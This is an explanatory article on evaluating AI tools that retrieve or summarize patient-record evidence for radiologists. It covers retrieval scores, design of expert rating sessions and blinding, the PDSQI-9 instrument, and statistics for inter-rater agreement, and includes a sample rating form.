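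The drawback is that the radiologists knew more than they would in practice. Someone who knows that a brain tumor appeared six months later may read a sentence about an ordinary headache as an early sign of it. McInerney and colleagues accepted this drawback because the design let them test accurate diagnoses that a radiologist might not have considered at the time of the scan.

### The scores

| Tool | AUROC | Average precision | NDCG | Precision at 20 | Recall at 20 | Validated precision at 20 |
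|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.578 | 0.045 | 0.407 | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| ClinicalBERT similarity | 0.508 | 0.021 | 0.279 | 0.029 | 0.055 | not rated |
| Indicator | 0.531 | 0.036 | 0.350 | 0.074 | 0.126 | not rated |
| Description | 0.782 | 0.093 | 0.425 | 0.137 | 0.261 | not rated |
| Hierarchy | 0.842 | 0.106 | 0.447 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.186 |

All the columns except the last use the reference set. On that set, the Hierarchy version beat word matching on every score, and its precision at 20 was 69% higher. The precisions look low partly because only about 2% of the sentences were relevant. The radiologists marked about 11 sentences per query, so even a perfect ranking would have had a precision at 20 of at most about 0.57.

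Word matching had a low AUROC because it gave a score of zero to most of the relevant sentences. Only 361 of the 1,840 sentences marked relevant (20%) shared any scored words with the query. If those had ranked above all the irrelevant sentences and the other 80% had been in random order, the AUROC would have been about 0.60, close to the actual 0.578. Most of the 361 named a diagnosis the patient already had, or listed that diagnosis among several possibilities. The queries probably made word matching harder too, because they used official descriptions such as "Other Forms Of Heart Disease", which doctors would rarely write in a note.

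The size of the AUROC gap also depends on how AUROC is calculated. The 0.842 comes from ranking each sentence within its own record. When the team instead pooled sentences from all the records and ranked them by raw weight, the Hierarchy version's AUROC fell to 0.679, while word matching got 0.588. The drop is probably because the weights in each record add up to 1, so a good sentence gets a smaller weight in a long record than in a short one. Average precision barely changed for the Hierarchy version (0.110). Ranking within the record is closer to what a radiologist would see, but anyone who quotes only the AUROC should say which method was used.

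The team also trained the same versions on MIMIC-III, which holds intensive care records from another Boston hospital, and tested them on the Brigham patients. The Description version trained on MIMIC-III had a precision at 20 of 0.146, slightly higher than that of the best tool trained on Brigham's own records. The team called the result surprising and took it as a promising sign that such tools could work at other hospitals.

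The Hierarchy version's validated precision was only 8% higher than that of word matching, at 0.186 against 0.173. If the 900 sentences were split evenly between the two tools, that is a difference of about 6 relevant sentences out of 450. In the introduction, the team wrote that variants of its model "significantly outperform" the untrained methods, both on the reference set and in clinicians' ratings. But the radiologists rated only one variant against one untrained method, and the results table has no confidence interval or significance test for either measure. The uncertainty around the two precision figures is larger than the gap between them, so the evidence for the trained tool comes almost entirely from the reference set.

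### Why word matching improved when a radiologist saw its output

On average, word matching returned 1.7 marked sentences in its top 20, but the rater accepted 3.5. The Hierarchy version's averages were 2.9 and 3.7. McInerney and colleagues described the precision on the reference set as "similar" to the validated precision. That is fair for the trained tool, but word matching's precision roughly doubled when the rater judged its results.

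One possible reason is that the annotators missed relevant sentences. They had to check up to 1,000 sentences against four or five diagnoses, while the rater looked at 20 sentences for one diagnosis. Word matching may have gained more from the rater's closer review because it tends to return repeats. If doctors mention a diagnosis in several notes, each mention matches the query, even if the annotator marked only one. The team ranked only unique sentences, which should remove exact copies but not reworded ones. In the 2024 follow-up, clinicians noticed 21 near-duplicate pieces of evidence, which the researchers left out of the results.

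Judging the missing sentences can change a comparison considerably. *BEIR* (2021), which compared search systems on many datasets, had annotators judge unmarked results from a collection of COVID-19 research without knowing which system had returned them. The NDCG at 10 of a neural system called ANCE rose from 0.654, slightly below word matching, to 0.735, well above it. The original judgments had favored word matching because they covered most of its top results. The Boston radiologists read the records themselves instead of a pool of search results, so there is no reason to expect the same bias in their study, and the missing marks may well have hurt word matching more.

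The team expected confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes, to raise validated precision. A radiologist who sees a sentence on a list of supposed evidence for a brain tumor may look for a connection that would not have come to mind while reading the whole record. Hiding the tools' names does not prevent this, since every sentence on the list is still presented as evidence. The bias could even help word matching more, because its sentences often contain the query's own words and look relevant at first glance.

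Experiments on a related problem, in which people see a model's judgment before giving their own, show that the effect can be large:

- Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had assessors judge whether cited passages supported the statements in AI-written answers. The assessors agreed with the language model GPT-4o on 56% of items when they worked from scratch, and on 72% when they saw its label first. The two groups of items covered different topics, however, and when an independent judge reviewed a sample, that judge agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have come from corrected mistakes.
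- In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labeled the topics of transcripts. Their agreement with a language model, corrected for chance, averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.
- Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Registrar*, found almost no effect. Pathologists extracted details from 893 cancer reports with a model's draft in front of them, and from 196 of the same reports without it. Chance-corrected agreement differed by only 0.015 on average.

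The pathologists filled in fixed fields, such as the type of operation, that a report usually states outright. Whether a sentence is relevant to a suspected diagnosis is much more a matter of opinion, so a suggestion can influence the answer more easily.

The order of the sentences may also have affected the ratings. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes earlier research showing that people who first see items of low relevance tend to rate later items higher. More than 80% of the sentences in the Boston ratings were irrelevant, so weak evidence could have looked good by comparison.

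The last explanation is that the cases were different. The ratings cover only seven patients, and a few with long histories of the queried disease could have raised both tools' scores. The rater may also have been more generous than the annotators. But the change in queries between the rounds should have lowered word matching's score. The rater used only queries from the existing tree of categories, while the annotators also invented some, and word matching did unusually well on the invented ones. Its precision at 20 on the annotators' queries from the tree must therefore have been below 0.085, so the rise to 0.173 is larger than those two figures suggest.

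The published results don't show which of these explanations is right. The team could have tested them by having another radiologist mark the relevant sentences for the 12 rated instances before anyone saw the output. If word matching's precision against those marks had also been about 0.17, the difference would have come from the cases. If it had been nearer 0.085, missed sentences or lenient rating would have been the likely cause. To reduce the bias, the researchers in the 2024 follow-up had clinicians review the record and estimate the likelihood of each diagnosis before seeing any model output. They also asked whether the clinician remembered each piece of evidence from that review. The initial review alone took almost three minutes per patient.

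### Queries that annotators invented while reading

The annotators could add a category to the tree when none of the existing ones fitted. The scores for these invented queries are very different from the scores for all queries:

| | Word matching, all queries | Hierarchy, all queries | Word matching, invented queries | Hierarchy, invented queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.578 | 0.842 | 0.699 | 0.831 |
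| Average precision | 0.045 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| NDCG | 0.407 | 0.447 | 0.511 | 0.338 |
| Precision at 20 | 0.085 | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0.069 |
| Recall at 20 | 0.163 | 0.275 | 0.336 | 0.209 |

McInerney and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order in which the annotators worked. An annotator who found no category for a relevant sentence was likely to create one directly about that sentence, often using the same words. These scores therefore overstate how well word matching would work in practice.

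A second cause may be that the trained versions had never seen the invented categories during training. This could explain why the Hierarchy version's recall fell from 0.275 to 0.209, but not why word matching's recall doubled, because word matching is not trained on the categories. The Hierarchy version kept its lead on AUROC, but on these queries a radiologist reading 20 sentences would have been better off with word matching.

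Other kinds of search tests have the same problem. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) compares a trained search system with BM25, a standard word-matching method, on five sets of questions. The trained system did better on all of them except SQuAD, whose annotators wrote each question after seeing the passage that answers it. The researchers said the likely reasons were that the questions and passages share words and that the passages come from a small number of articles.

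*FormBench* (2026), a test of patent search, shows how much of a score can depend on shared wording. A language model had written each query from the passage the search was supposed to find. When another model reworded 1,500 of the queries to reduce their overlap with the passages, BM25's NDCG at 10 fell by 77%, from 0.377 to 0.085, and BM25 dropped from third place to sixth. The scores of six neural systems fell by between 43% and 52%. Nobody has checked whether the new queries kept their meaning, so part of the loss may come from missing information.

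People who have not searched yet know only their task and what they knew before. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) call this limit the information-access boundary in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*. Queries that use terms from the answers break it. The researchers studied 77,004 queries that eight language models wrote from short task descriptions. For a task about the symptoms of mad cow disease in humans, one model used the term "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which was in neither the description nor any query that people had written for the task. About 7% of the specific terms in the models' queries seemed to come from the answers, though a manual check confirmed only about two thirds of the flagged terms. Instructing the models to avoid such terms did not eliminate them, so queries written by a language model need checking too.

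In a study like the Boston one, radiologists could add any missing categories after reading the later reports but before opening the earlier notes. If they still think of a new query while marking sentences, the data file should record when they added it. The program can then score those queries separately, as McInerney and colleagues did.

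## Designing the rating session

In a rating session, specialists read a tool's output and record their judgments on a form. The rater in the Boston study by McInerney and colleagues only had to judge relevance. When a language model writes the summary, raters must also check whether each statement is true. The evaluator chooses the raters, the material they see, the questions and the scale, and any of these choices can change the scores.

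For a small rating session, Ahsan and colleagues compared two language models, Mistral-Instruct and Flan-T5, with an older search method that returns the 20 sentences closest in meaning to a list of the diagnosis's risk factors. The records came from MIMIC-III and from the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital. They chose patients who had a brain scan within 48 hours of arriving, because emergency doctors often have to diagnose patients they don't know. A radiologist listed the diagnoses discussed in the scan reports, and each pair of patient and diagnosis became a possible case.

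### Who rates

The best raters are the people who will use the summary. Ahsan's team built its tool for radiologists who read brain scans, and its raters were three neuroradiologists with 25, 15 and 8 years of experience. Only the most senior had worked on language models before.

Clinicians in different roles may rate the same summary differently. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied impressions, the short conclusions at the end of radiology reports. For 200 CT reports of cancer patients, they compared the original impression with one from a model trained on the hospital's own reports and one from a general-purpose language model. The radiologists who wrote the originals preferred them to the general model's versions by 48.5 percentage points, and other radiologists did so by 28.7 points. Oncologists, who use impressions to treat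 patients, had no significant preference. The general model's impressions averaged 75 words, against 41 for the originals. Radiologists rated them very low for conciseness, but oncologists found them slightly clearer. The lead authors work for the vendor of the hospital-trained model, which performed about as well as the human writers in most comparisons, but the difference between reader groups doesn't depend on that result.

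Clinicians are also imperfect stand-ins for families. Han (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, had GPT-4o mini summarize notes on 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Two pediatric cardiologists and two parents of heart patients rated each summary on a four-point scale. The parents' mean helpfulness scores were between 3.25 and 3.36, while the cardiologists' mean score for how helpful the summaries would be to a family was 2.97. The gap was statistically significant, though the test did not account for each person rating several summaries. The parents were also reading about other people's children and were already more comfortable with language models than the cardiologists were.

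None of those parents had medical training, and only the cardiologists rated accuracy. This makes sense because a reader can find a summary clear and helpful without noticing that it is wrong. A detailed rubric may narrow the gap between lay and expert raters. According to AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports*, lay people and radiologists who used one agreed closely on how safe such reports were to release.

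Dividing the rating work in the same way could save money when evaluating record summaries for radiologists. Any clinician who reads notes well can check whether a statement is in the record, but only radiologists should judge whether it helps them read the scan.

### What the raters see

Because relevance depends on the suspected diagnosis, Ahsan and colleagues gave all their raters the same scenario. They asked raters to imagine reviewing an emergency patient's scan, suspecting the stated diagnosis because of it, and wanting to know whether the evidence supported that diagnosis. Without a shared scenario, each rater would have to make one up, and some disagreements would come from differences between those scenarios.

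The raters also need the source record, because some of the false statements in this study were ones a specialist would expect to read. For a patient with suspected chemoradiation necrosis (tissue death after cancer treatment), Mistral-Instruct's summary included a history of the condition, which appears nowhere in the record. For a patient with suspected demyelination (loss of the insulation around nerve fibers), Flan-T5's summary included made-up numbness and tingling. A rater who saw only the summaries would probably have marked both statements as very useful.

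Checking was manageable because each item came from a single note. When a summary draws on 400 notes, the tool should link every statement to its note, or the evaluator should find the likely passages beforehand. Links do not help the rater find omissions. If the record is short, the rater can find them by reading everything first. In *Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis*, a study of summaries of patients' imaging histories, the doctors read all the reports in date order before they opened the summaries. Reading first also reduces confirmation bias. For long records, someone else has to list the important facts in advance, which means building a small reference set.

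The order of the summaries should be random and different for each rater. The doctors in the imaging study saw summaries labeled A, B and C, each letter standing for one model. If the letters stay the same from patient to patient, raters can learn that B is usually the wordy one, so reassigning the letters for each patient is safer.

### How blinding fails

Blinding means that raters do not know which tool or person produced the text they are rating. Hiding the names is easy, but the text often reveals its source. To keep the form the same for every tool, Ahsan's team asked whether each item was in the note even for the search method, which can only copy from it. But the radiologists almost certainly noticed the difference, because the language models wrote lines such as "The patient has a TBI" (traumatic brain injury), while the search method returned long runs of capitals and abbreviations.

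Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, measured how often blinded raters could still identify who wrote a summary. Seven general practitioners wrote 70 simulated patient records. GPT-4 and a practitioner each summarized every record, and three other practitioners rated both summaries. The raters identified the author correctly in 89.8% of 420 judgments. They scored the practitioners' summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 against 7.00 out of 10. Because they could usually tell which was which, a preference for colleagues or against AI could explain a gap of that size, as could the padding they found in GPT-4's summaries.

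Blinding worked better, though still not well, in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026). Ten specialists each summarized the published research on one clinical question, and three language models answered the same questions. Each specialist then rated all four summaries for each of five questions other than their own and guessed which of the four a person had written. They were right in 32 of 50 cases (64%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random.

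Some of the clues to authorship had little to do with medical quality. Some of the AI summaries called themselves a "systematic review", and one specialist had written "inhalation of 100%" without the word "oxygen". Other clues, such as well-chosen references and signs of clinical judgment, were part of the quality, so editing them out would have damaged the summary. Guesses about authorship did not always decide the rating. One specialist correctly identified the human text but thought that GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dose ranges.

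Raters' scores correlate with who they think wrote the text. In *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, the impressions that a radiologist took for human work averaged 18.1 points, while those the radiologist took for AI work averaged 13.4. The belief may have lowered the scores, or poor impressions may have made the radiologist suspect AI. Readers outside the specialty may be easier to blind, but they are also less able to judge the content. Zanardo, Albano and Molinari (2026) found in *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* that non-specialists were especially likely to mistake AI reports on spine scans for human ones.

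Evaluators can still limit the damage by giving all summaries the same font and layout and deleting phrases in which a model describes its own output. They should not change the length, because users will have to read the extra words too. They should also ask raters to guess authorship only once, after the last case. Shemtob's raters guessed after every summary, which must have kept authorship on their minds. Evaluators should report how often the guesses were right, along with the scores.

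### Ahsan's two questions and the "weak correlation" category

Once they had confirmed that an item was in the note, the radiologists in the study by Ahsan and colleagues rated its relevance on five levels:

| Level | Suspected diagnosis | Evidence the tool gave | Why it got this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very useful | Bleeding inside the skull | Recent brain surgery, now on blood thinners | Surgery leaves some blood, and the drugs raise the risk |
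| Useful | Stroke from a blocked artery | Calcified clot in a brain artery | A clot fits the diagnosis, but calcium suggests it is old |
| Partially useful | Chemoradiation necrosis | Seizures, a brain abscess, chemotherapy and radiation | Only the cancer treatment is relevant |
| Weak correlation | Air inside the skull | Motorcycle accident | An accident makes a head injury more likely, which can let air in |
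| Not useful | Small vessel disease | At risk of endocarditis | It does not help with the diagnosis |

Weak correlation covers evidence that is true in general but of almost no use for the patient being assessed. For example, a patient with suspected low pressure inside the skull may have a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. Shunts sometimes drain too much and cause low pressure, but most people with a shunt do not have the condition, so a radiologist learns little from a sentence pointing out the shunt. A language model can produce many statements like this because its training text covers a wide range of known risk factors.

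The weak-correlation category is worth copying because a yes-or-no form doesn't show when raters interpret the question differently. One rater would accept the motorcycle accident because accidents do cause head injuries, while another who agrees with that would reject it because it doesn't help with this scan. With a separate category, the evaluator can calculate the results with weak correlations counted as either relevant or irrelevant. This choice also affects automatic scoring. When weak correlations counted as irrelevant, the scores from the team's model judge usually matched the radiologists' scores less closely.

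"Partially useful" works less well because it describes how many parts of a statement are relevant, while the other levels describe how relevant the statement is. It therefore doesn't fit well between weak and useful. It never applied to Flan-T5, which did not combine several reasons in one item, and the raters never used it for the search method. Splitting every summary into single facts before the session would make this level unnecessary.

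The results were:

| Tool | Items rated, MIMIC-III | Useful, MIMIC-III | Items rated, Brigham | Useful, Brigham | Hallucinated, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 44 | 47.7% | 91 | 59.0% | 4.9% |
| Flan-T5 | 67 | 41.5% | 117 | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| Search method | 160 | 34.4% | 160 | 39.7% | none possible |

The search method always returned 20 sentences per case, which gives 160 items for the eight cases from each hospital. Mistral-Instruct had the highest share of useful items on both sets, but its lead over Flan-T5 on MIMIC-III was about three items out of 44.

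These percentages are a form of precision, so they favor a tool that returns little. On MIMIC-III, the search method returned about 55 useful sentences and Mistral-Instruct about 21, although some of the 55 may have been repeats. In a separate check on recall, radiologists flagged 200 notes that contained evidence for later diagnoses. The search method found 80.4% of those notes, Flan-T5 70.0% and Mistral-Instruct 58.2%, the reverse of their order in the ratings. A radiologist with only two minutes might still prefer Mistral-Instruct's shorter list.

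One case shows that evidence against a diagnosis can matter more than evidence for it. A patient's scan suggested demyelination, which can look like a type of brain tumor called a glioma. The radiologist preferred the search method because it returned sentences from a pathology report showing that the patient had a glioma. Both language models had been prompted only for risks and signs of the suspected disease. A rating form should therefore let raters mark an item as useful evidence against the diagnosis.

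To save effort, the team dropped every diagnosis with more than 20 pieces of evidence. Nobody measured how this affected the scores. It may have lowered them by removing many easy, useful items for patients whose disease is well documented, or raised them by removing the worst failures of a model that found "evidence" in nearly every note. The search method could never exceed the limit because it always returned exactly 20 sentences. The results also don't cover long lists, which a busy radiologist would find hardest to use. A better way to save time is to keep these cases and have raters judge 20 randomly chosen items from each list. The share of useful items in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole list.

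### Four types of question

| Type | Example | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single usefulness score | How useful is this summary, from 1 to 5? | Deciding whether a tool is worth more work | Doesn't show what is wrong |
| Criterion scores | How complete is it? How concise? | Finding out what to improve | Slow, and raters disagree on some criteria |
| Error counts | Which statements lack support? Which needed facts are missing? | Safety checks | Needs the source and agreed definitions |
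| Pairwise preference | Which of these two would you rather use? | Choosing between tools of similar quality | The winner may still be bad |

The headache study shows why one type of feedback is rarely enough. The specialists started from 10 points for each criterion and took off one for every flaw. The human summaries and those of the best model, Claude Sonnet, scored almost the same on correctness (9.14 and 9.12) and the same on conciseness. The human summaries scored higher on overall usefulness (8.14 to 7.34), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the specialists picked the human summary as their favorite in 26 of 50 cases. Their comments explained part of the difference. They valued good judgment about which treatment to try, but the form had no criterion for it.

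A good overall score can also hide specific errors. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, four neuroradiologists judged 30 summaries written for patients. In 83% of their answers, they said the summary represented the report very well or extremely well. Yet in 18% they said it played down a finding, and in 12% that it overstated one. A form that counts only omissions and hallucinations would miss both kinds of error.

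Shemtob's raters preferred the practitioners' summaries overall, but found that GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important. A single score would have hidden that advantage, which may matter more to a radiologist than a few extra words.

Preference judgments don't require raters to agree on what a score of 4 means. But they depend heavily on who is choosing, as the oncologists and radiologists in the impression study showed. Raters should also be able to answer "no difference" and "neither is usable".

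*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, in which the rater corrects a summary until it is acceptable and a program counts the changed characters. This suits drafts that a doctor will sign, such as discharge letters, better than summaries that a radiologist reads once and closes. The count can also understate a serious error, since changing "no metastases" to "metastases" removes only three characters, including the space.

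Croxford's team also points out that a yes-or-no question is simple to answer but treats a small slip like a serious error, while a scale with many levels gives raters more room to disagree. Every level on a scale needs a description. In *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Evaluate AI-Generated Summaries for Radiologists* (Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues, 2025), seven of ten radiologists preferred a version of a scale that described every level to one that described only the ends. All the scales on a form should also run in the same direction. On Shemtob's form, 1 was the best answer to the eight criterion questions but 10 was the best overall score, which could lead raters to mark the wrong end.

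### PDSQI-9

Evaluators who don't want to write their own form can start from PDSQI-9, which *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presented. The form adapts an older one for rating notes that doctors write. The team came from the University of Wisconsin and several partners, including Epic Systems, which sells medical record software. Nine people, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised the questions over three rounds until they agreed.

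Eight of the nine attributes have a five-point scale with a description for most or all levels, and the ninth is a yes-or-no question about stigmatizing language. For "Thorough", 5 means nothing relevant is missing, 3 means one fact the reader needed is missing, and 1 means more than one is. According to the instructions, if a consultant tells the family doctor to order a bone density scan, the summary needs to mention it because the family doctor has to act. If the consultant has already ordered the scan, the information is only good to know. When checking for hallucinations, raters do not count it as an error if the summary repeats a mistake from the doctor's note.

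For the validation, three language models summarized the notes of 200 patients. The team prompted the models to make mistakes in many summaries to get a wide range of quality. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, and their scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst. On 48 summaries, the two senior physicians' scores did not differ significantly from those of the five junior physicians.

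The reliability figures measure how consistently the raters scored each attribute. The middle column is the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of the five junior raters. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance. A value of 1 is perfect for both.

| Attribute | ICC, average of raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
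| Cited (sources given and correct) | 0.947 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.421 |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized (draws facts together) | 0.611 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| All attributes | 0.867 | 0.575 |

The team emphasizes a reliability of 0.867, but that figure applies only to scores averaged over five raters. The standard conversion to one rater gives about 0.57, close to the overall alpha. With one or two physicians per summary, the scores for accuracy and usefulness are therefore much noisier than 0.867 suggests. Raters agreed most on attributes they could see on the page, such as citations and length. The deliberately bad summaries probably raised the figures as well, because they are easy to tell from good ones, whereas summaries from two decent tools would be harder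 to tell apart.

PDSQI-9 also needs changes before radiologists can use it. It assumes a doctor preparing for a clinic visit with three to five earlier notes, and radiology was not among the 11 specialties of the intended readers. It has no query, so the evaluator would have to add the suspected diagnosis to the instructions for "Useful" and "Thorough". The raters scored summaries of longer notes lower on "Thorough" and disagreed more about them, and both problems may be worse for records with hundreds of notes.

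### How long it takes

The median PDSQI-9 evaluation took the junior physicians 10.9 minutes, including the time to read about 3,000 words of notes. Ahsan's radiologists spent about 16 hours on the whole exercise, including nine hours working through roughly 640 items at a little under a minute each. Lozano's instructions estimated one hour per question, but the specialists spent over 120 hours on 50 sets of four summaries, more than twice the estimate.

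Having two raters score two tools on 30 cases requires 120 evaluations, or about 22 hours at the PDSQI-9 pace. That pace is only possible with short records. Training takes extra time but is worth it. The PDSQI-9 raters discussed three example cases with senior physicians in a live session, practiced for several days, and then scored three more cases on their own before the evaluation began. Timing those last three cases would also have given a realistic estimate for the full set.

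### What to report

Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, offer a 24-item checklist for studies of medical summaries written by language models. They had reviewed 216 studies and found that 98% cited no reporting standard. For the rating session, the checklist items come down to these:

- how many experts rated, and the statistical reason for that number, with at least two independent experts for each summary
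- the questionnaire, with its criteria and scales
- how the evaluators hid the source of each summary and randomized the order
- how far the raters agreed, and how the evaluators settled disagreements
- the mean, standard deviation and confidence interval for each criterion
- a sample size based on a power analysis, which calculates how many cases are needed to detect a difference of a given size
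- how the evaluators looked for hallucinations

By this list, Ahsan's study does well on the questionnaire and the search for hallucinations. It falls short on independent raters, since all three radiologists judged the same items for only one patient, and the time available determined its sample size. Sample sizes are often set this way, and it is better to say so than to invent a calculation afterwards.

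The checklist is new, and nobody has yet tested it on published studies. All 11 experts on the panel work in one country. It would also be useful to report the exact scenario, the hours each rater spent, any cases left out and why, and how often raters guessed the source.

### A sample form for one case

This form is for the 58-year-old woman with the headache, using the query "brain tumor". The tool's summary was "Treated breast cancer, six weeks of morning headaches and a recent seizure." Before the session, the evaluator splits the summary into single facts, links each one to the note most likely to support it, and has an annotator list the important facts in the record. The example answers come from an imaginary rater.

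Case 7, summary K. You are reading this patient's CT scan in the emergency department, and the scan makes you suspect a brain tumor.

1. For each statement, open the linked note. If the statement is not in the record, leave the last two columns empty.

| Statement | In the record? (yes / yes, but a detail is wrong / no) | How useful for this patient? (very / somewhat / true but too weak to matter / not) | For or against a tumor? |
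|---|---|---|---|
| Treated breast cancer | yes | very | for |
| Six weeks of morning headaches | yes | somewhat | for |
| Recent seizure | no | | |

2. If you answered "no" or "a detail is wrong", could the error have changed how you read the scan? (yes / no) *Yes, the seizure.*

3. How useful is the whole summary for reading this scan? *2*
   - 5: I would want it for every case like this one
   - 4: it helps, with small faults
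   - 3: it helps a little
   - 2: it costs more time than it saves
   - 1: it could mislead me

4. The software now locks your answers and shows the annotator's list. Which of these missing facts did you need?

| Fact missing from the summary | Needed for this scan? (yes / good to know / no) |
|---|---|
| New difficulty finding words | yes |
| Both optic discs swollen | yes |
| Unsteady on her feet since last month | good to know |
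| Brain MRI in 2021 showed no metastases | yes |

5. Minutes spent on this case: *9*

6. After the last case only: which summaries do you think came from the same tool, and what made you think so?

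## Measuring how far raters agree

Evaluators should check how often two specialists gave the same judgment on the same item before averaging their judgments, because an average can hide strong disagreement. If one radiologist gives a summary 5 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the mean is 3, the same as for a summary that both rated 3. Disagreement also limits how well any tool can score. If two radiologists mark different sentences as relevant, a tool that matches one of them perfectly will still score badly against the other.

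If raters often disagree, the results would probably change with other specialists as raters. Raters who agree can still be wrong, since two specialists can make the same mistake.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same judgment. Its weakness is that raters will agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose radiologists A and B each judge whether 100 sentences are relevant to a suspected brain tumor:

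| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| A: not relevant | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 24 + 54 = 78 sentences, so the observed agreement is 0.78. If both had assigned each label as often as they did, but at random, they would have agreed on "relevant" for 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of the sentences and on "not relevant" for 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.54.

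kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the two radiologists achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If A had marked 12 sentences and B 14, with two in common, they would have agreed on 78 of the 100, but kappa would be 0.03. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms.

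### Measures for scales and for several raters

On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a full disagreement, just like ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. A four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap with linear weights, and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights. Plain and weighted kappa both compare two raters. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two, but it ignores the order of the categories.

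The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats scores as numbers and estimates how much of their variance comes from real differences between the items:

ICC for one rater = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(raters) is the variance that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and V(rest) is everything else. If the evaluator only cares whether raters put the summaries in the same order, V(raters) drops out of the formula. Averaging the scores of k raters cancels some of the noise, so the ICC of the average is higher:

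ICC for the average of k raters = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁), where ICC₁ is the value for one rater

An ICC of 0.40 for one rater becomes 0.57 for the average of two raters and 0.77 for the average of five, even though the raters agree no more closely. Readers therefore can't interpret an ICC without knowing which form a study used. Geijer and colleagues also cite a suggestion that an ICC should be based on at least three raters and 30 varied observations. Small evaluations rarely meet both conditions. For example, Ahsan and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.68 among three radiologists, but it was based on a single patient.

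Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of raters, any type of scale and missing ratings, so it suits sessions where each specialist sees only some of the cases.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If p is the overall share of "yes" answers, AC1's chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). When nearly all the answers are the same, this shrinks toward zero, while kappa's chance agreement grows toward 1. The two measures coincide when half of the answers are "yes". AC2 is the version for ordered scales and gives partial credit for near misses.

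| Data | Two raters | Several raters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if ratings are missing |
| Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha or Gwet's AC2 |
| Total scores and other numbers | ICC | ICC |
| Answers mostly the same | AC1 or AC2 next to kappa, with the raw counts | AC1 or AC2 next to alpha, with the raw counts |
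| Sentences marked in a long record | Overlap F1 | Mean overlap F1 across all pairs |

### When one annotator marks far more than the other

Overlap F1 is the F1 score used to evaluate search tools, with one annotator's marks in place of the tool's output. It is useful for data like that of McInerney and colleagues, for whom two Boston radiologists marked the same four instances. On the ten queries they shared, the radiologists marked 40 sentences in common, Annotator 1 marked 13 more, and Annotator 2 marked 110 more.

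If they had read 1,000 sentences for each query, percent agreement would be 98.8%, almost all of it about sentences that neither would ever mark. Overlap F1 ignores those sentences:

F1 = 2 × 40 / (53 + 150) = 80/203 = 0.39

F1 is the same whichever annotator takes the place of the tool. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) showed that it also needs no further correction for chance. If d is the number of items that both raters marked, and b and c are the numbers that only the first and only the second marked, Cohen's kappa approaches 2d / (b + c + 2d), the formula for F1, as the number of unmarked items grows. With 10,000 judgments, the Boston kappa would already be 0.39.

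Carpentier and colleagues applied the formula to two radiologists who listed every lesion on the MRI scans of 84 children, and got a kappa of 0.82. When the team compared only whether each radiologist had found any lesion in a child, kappa rose to 0.92. An evaluator who checks whether two annotators picked the same notes, instead of the same sentences, should expect a similar increase.

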